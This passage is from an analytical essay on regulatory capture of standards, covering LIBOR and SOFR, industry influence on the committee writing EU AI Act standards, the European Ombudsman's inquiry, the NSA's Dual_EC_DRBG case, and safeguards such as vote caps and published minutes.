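|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.075% | 5.075% |
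| 1 | 5.065% | 5.065% |
| 4 | 5.035% | 5.035% |
| 5 | 5.014% | 4.776% |

A change of one basis point in an interest rate is worth $250,000 on a $10 billion position that pays three months' interest, which can be enough to give someone a reason to lie. When British and American authorities fined Barclays in 2012, the British regulator reported at least 173 requests to the bank's staff for dollar quotes that would suit traders' positions. During the financial crisis, Barclays also quoted low rates to avoid looking weaker than other banks. Several other banks paid large fines too.

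This was plainly capture of the data, since LIBOR's users wanted to know what borrowing cost and some banks deliberately reported something else. Wrongdoing by individuals was harder to prove, because each quote was an opinion about a loan the bank might never take out. In 2025, Britain's Supreme Court quashed two traders' convictions because the trial judges had told juries that a quote influenced by trading interests could never be genuine. The Court thought the juries should have decided whether the quotes were genuine.

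Dollar contracts now mostly use the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from real overnight loans backed by government bonds. SOFR is the median rate, weighted by loan size, in a market worth more than $1 trillion a day. A bank could try to raise it by borrowing $10 billion at one percentage point above the market rate, but it would pay about $280,000 extra per day and add only 1% to the volume, which would hardly move the median.

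The change had a drawback, because SOFR doesn't measure quite the same thing. LIBOR rose when banks looked riskier, but SOFR mostly doesn't, because it is based on loans backed by government bonds. AI regulators may face a similar choice between asking developers how often their models misbehave and counting cases in the developers' logs. Logs are harder to falsify than opinions, but some misbehaviour may never be recorded. A developer can also mislead people with accurate figures, for example by publishing only the best of many private test scores.

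### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, argues that technology companies dominate JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying. CEN and CENELEC don't publish the committee's membership, so the group's researchers searched LinkedIn and found 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part.

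| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55% of the 143 experts counted. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry still had a majority, but called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said that more than 200 experts had registered. If exactly 200 had registered, industry's true share could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the 57 uncounted experts were.

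Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some groups were more likely than others to mention their work online. That seems doubtful, because consultants can use JTC 21 membership to attract clients, while civil servants gain little from advertising it.

A later survey seems to contradict the count. In March 2025, a task group within JTC 21 asked experts about their backgrounds, and the European Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. Both results could be true if some consultants called themselves independent. Reclassifying all the consultants in the LinkedIn count as independent would put 62% of the people counted outside industry. CEN and CENELEC keep the survey results on a private platform, so outsiders can't check how the consultants described themselves.

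Companies also have different interests. The 54 company representatives include at least one from DEKRA, a testing business that could profit from stricter rules on outside assessment. More than half of the 54 work for European firms, and nearly a quarter, about 13, work for American ones. Those 13 make up about 9% of everyone in the count, the same share as civil society.

A headcount can also understate a company's influence. A multinational can join the national body in each country where it has an office. One expert recalled people from seven countries who gave very similar opinions and all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a leader must present the position that the national committee has agreed. An official in one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work closely and at most five wrote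 the text. A company that employs two of those five can have a large influence on the text, even if it has only a few people among 200.

### What the figures prove

The AI Act makes the public interest easier to identify than usual, because legislators have said the standards must protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The membership figures suggest that companies had the opportunity to weaken that protection, but they don't show that any requirement became weaker or that a company caused it.

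The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is better evidence. An expert who worked on both the international and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard to use this standard for the Act's quality management requirement. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also the European editor. The standard's definition of risk covered risks to an organisation, and the expert feared it would let companies weigh harm to people's rights against profit.

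The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose, and the experts wrote EN 18286 instead. If Europe had accepted the international standard, the case would come close to meeting the test. Companies also had an honest reason to prefer that standard, since it would have saved them from running two management systems. The evidence supports at most a failed attempt at capture, though the dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

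Some interviewees suspected that companies had caused such delays on purpose. Delay could benefit a company that wanted the EU to postpone the law, but it could hurt one that needed a standard to sell its products. Testing the suspicion would require a record of who raised each objection and whether it had merit.

A more conclusive study would follow a single requirement through every draft. Suppose an early draft of the bias standard required providers to investigate any gap of more than five percentage points between groups, and the final text raised the threshold to ten. Researchers would need to know who asked for the change, what evidence they gave, and whether experts without a stake in the result agreed. JTC 21's confidentiality rules keep most of that information from outsiders.

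### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions but can't force them to change. In her opening letter that September, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and criticised its claim that it wasn't responsible for how standards bodies work. She found this claim hard to reconcile with the *James Elliott* ruling, which relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring of those bodies.

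The European Commission answered in February 2026 that it monitored the process closely but didn't hold a list of the experts' employers. The committee's private platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The Commission also argued that agendas, minutes and drafts aren't part of EU law, so the public has no special right to see them, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

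Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude every company that supplies AI systems, and much of the expertise with them. That is a good argument against banning people with conflicts of interest, but not against publishing who employs them. Data protection is also a weak objection to publishing, because JTC 21 could give the number of experts from each organisation without naming anyone.

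In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) acknowledged that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts to include more groups. The Ombudsman still wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open. She noted that the Court of Justice had ordered access to finished standards but had never decided whether the same public interest covered minutes and participant lists. On 27 November, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent.

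The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation law would increase transparency and help smaller companies take part, according to Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). But JTC 21 will have finished many of its first standards before the new rules apply, unless Parliament and the national governments act unusually fast.

### When the interested party is a state

Governments can capture standards too. The best-documented example is probably Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. Encryption depends on attackers being unable to predict such numbers. The US standards agency NIST approved the method in 2006, after the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had promoted it and supplied two fixed values for it.

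In 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose those values could have kept a secret that let them predict the output. In 2013, newspapers reported on leaked documents in which the NSA described gaining control of the standard's drafting. NIST then advised people to stop using the method and withdrew it in 2014.

A random number generator that somebody can predict is useless for security, so the public interest here was obvious. The NSA's role in the drafting is well established. Nobody has publicly proved that the agency kept the secret, but this is the most plausible explanation for a method that was also slow and that experts had criticised before publication.

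China's role in ISO/IEC 5259-4, the standard on training data that Europe adopted in 2025, looks different under the same test. China led the project, but nobody has identified a requirement that favours China over other users. According to 24 Chasa, China has also published translations of 15 of its national AI standards into languages including English and Lao. If another country adopts one of these standards, its officials should check whether it suits their needs, as they should with an American or European one.

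The random number case suggests that whether a standard comes from an ally or a rival is a poor guide to whether it can be trusted, since many of the organisations that used the method were American.

### Should public bodies write the standards?

Yeung and Shaw argue for public drafting of AI standards. The best reason is that writing a bias standard involves political choices. If a standard allows a hiring program to shortlist women at 80% of the rate for men, whoever wrote it has decided how much unequal treatment the law will tolerate. Voters can remove politicians who decide this badly, but not a committee of company experts. A public body would also have to follow the EU's rules on access to documents, which would make its drafts and minutes easier to obtain.

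Even if the Commission used its power to write common specifications, many of the experts it needed would work for the companies it regulates. A small team of officials might also rely more on whichever company explained the subject to them first.

Officials can be captured as well. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a Transparency International EU report, examined the EU's Omnibus I, which cut back two laws on corporate sustainability. It found that limited, closed-door consultations had given too large a role to big companies and businesses linked to the United States. The report treats this as a risk of capture, since attendance at meetings doesn't prove what changed the law. The NSA also worked through a public agency, NIST, and researchers exposed the weakness because NIST had published the method.

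It may be better for elected legislators or officials to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable, and for engineers to decide how to measure it. The two decisions won't always be fully separate, because the choice of measure can favour one group over another, but people who answer to the public would at least set the most political number.

### Which safeguards work

There is little direct evidence on how well different safeguards prevent capture, because standards bodies rarely introduce them in ways researchers can compare. As a rough check, the table gives a judgement of what each safeguard would probably have done in the four older cases.

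| Safeguard | Steel conduit vote | Boiler letter | Swedish vote | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each interest | Stopped it | Little effect | Stopped it, if Microsoft's partners counted with Microsoft | No effect, since banks supplied all the quotes |
| Disclosed affiliations | Little effect | Made customers suspicious | Helped expose it | Already in place |
| Funded public-interest seats | Changed the result, with five more votes for the proposal | Little effect | Little effect | No effect |
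| Open records | Little effect | Exposed it sooner | Little effect | Already in place, and did some harm |

Where decisions are made by vote, limiting each interest's share of the votes has the strongest support. The American National Standards Institute's usual criterion for safety standards is that no interest should hold more than a third of a committee's seats. The conduit dispute offers a small comparison, in which an expert panel approved the plastic conduit but an open meeting with no such limit rejected it. The fire association now requires at least 180 days of membership to vote at its technical meeting, which makes it harder to recruit voters at the last minute.

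If JTC 21's members voted as individuals, and the LinkedIn count were complete, a one-third limit would leave companies and consultancies with 32 votes against the other groups' 65. The remaining 46 industry experts could still draft and comment, so the committee would keep their knowledge. But national bodies cast the votes on European standards, so each country would need to apply the limit in its own committee. Consultants should be counted with the clients who pay them, and a company's employees in seven countries as one interest, because otherwise companies can easily get around the limit.

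Nobody can enforce such a limit without knowing who employs whom, so disclosure is useful even if it does little by itself. It can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Having to disclose this made these advisers exaggerate more, raising their average suggestion from about $20 to about $24. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough and earned less than those whose advisers disclosed nothing. Committees should be less vulnerable, because a competitor on the committee can challenge exaggerated claims.

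There is weaker evidence that funding seats for underrepresented groups limits capture. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. The European Commission pays them a total of about €4.2 million a year for their work on all standards, including AI. The trade unions get €366,000 of this and lead JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the drafts, but they have an interest in saying so. Their organisations have no vote, so a national body can ignore their objections. Without funding, though, they might not be able to take part.

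Open minutes let outsiders trace who asked for a change, but they may also make people more cautious. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, studied the US central bank's interest-rate committee after it learned in 1993 that the public would see transcripts of its meetings. The study found that less experienced members prepared more thoroughly but also became more reluctant to disagree, and that on balance their contributions became more informative.

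The timing of publication also matters. LIBOR's administrator published each bank's quote every day. During the crisis, this gave weak banks a reason to quote falsely low rates, because a high quote could frighten their lenders. After the scandal, the administrator delayed publication of individual quotes by three months. JTC 21 could similarly wait to publish its minutes until a draft goes to public enquiry. Experts could still change their minds in private while writing the draft, and national bodies would know before voting who had asked for each change.
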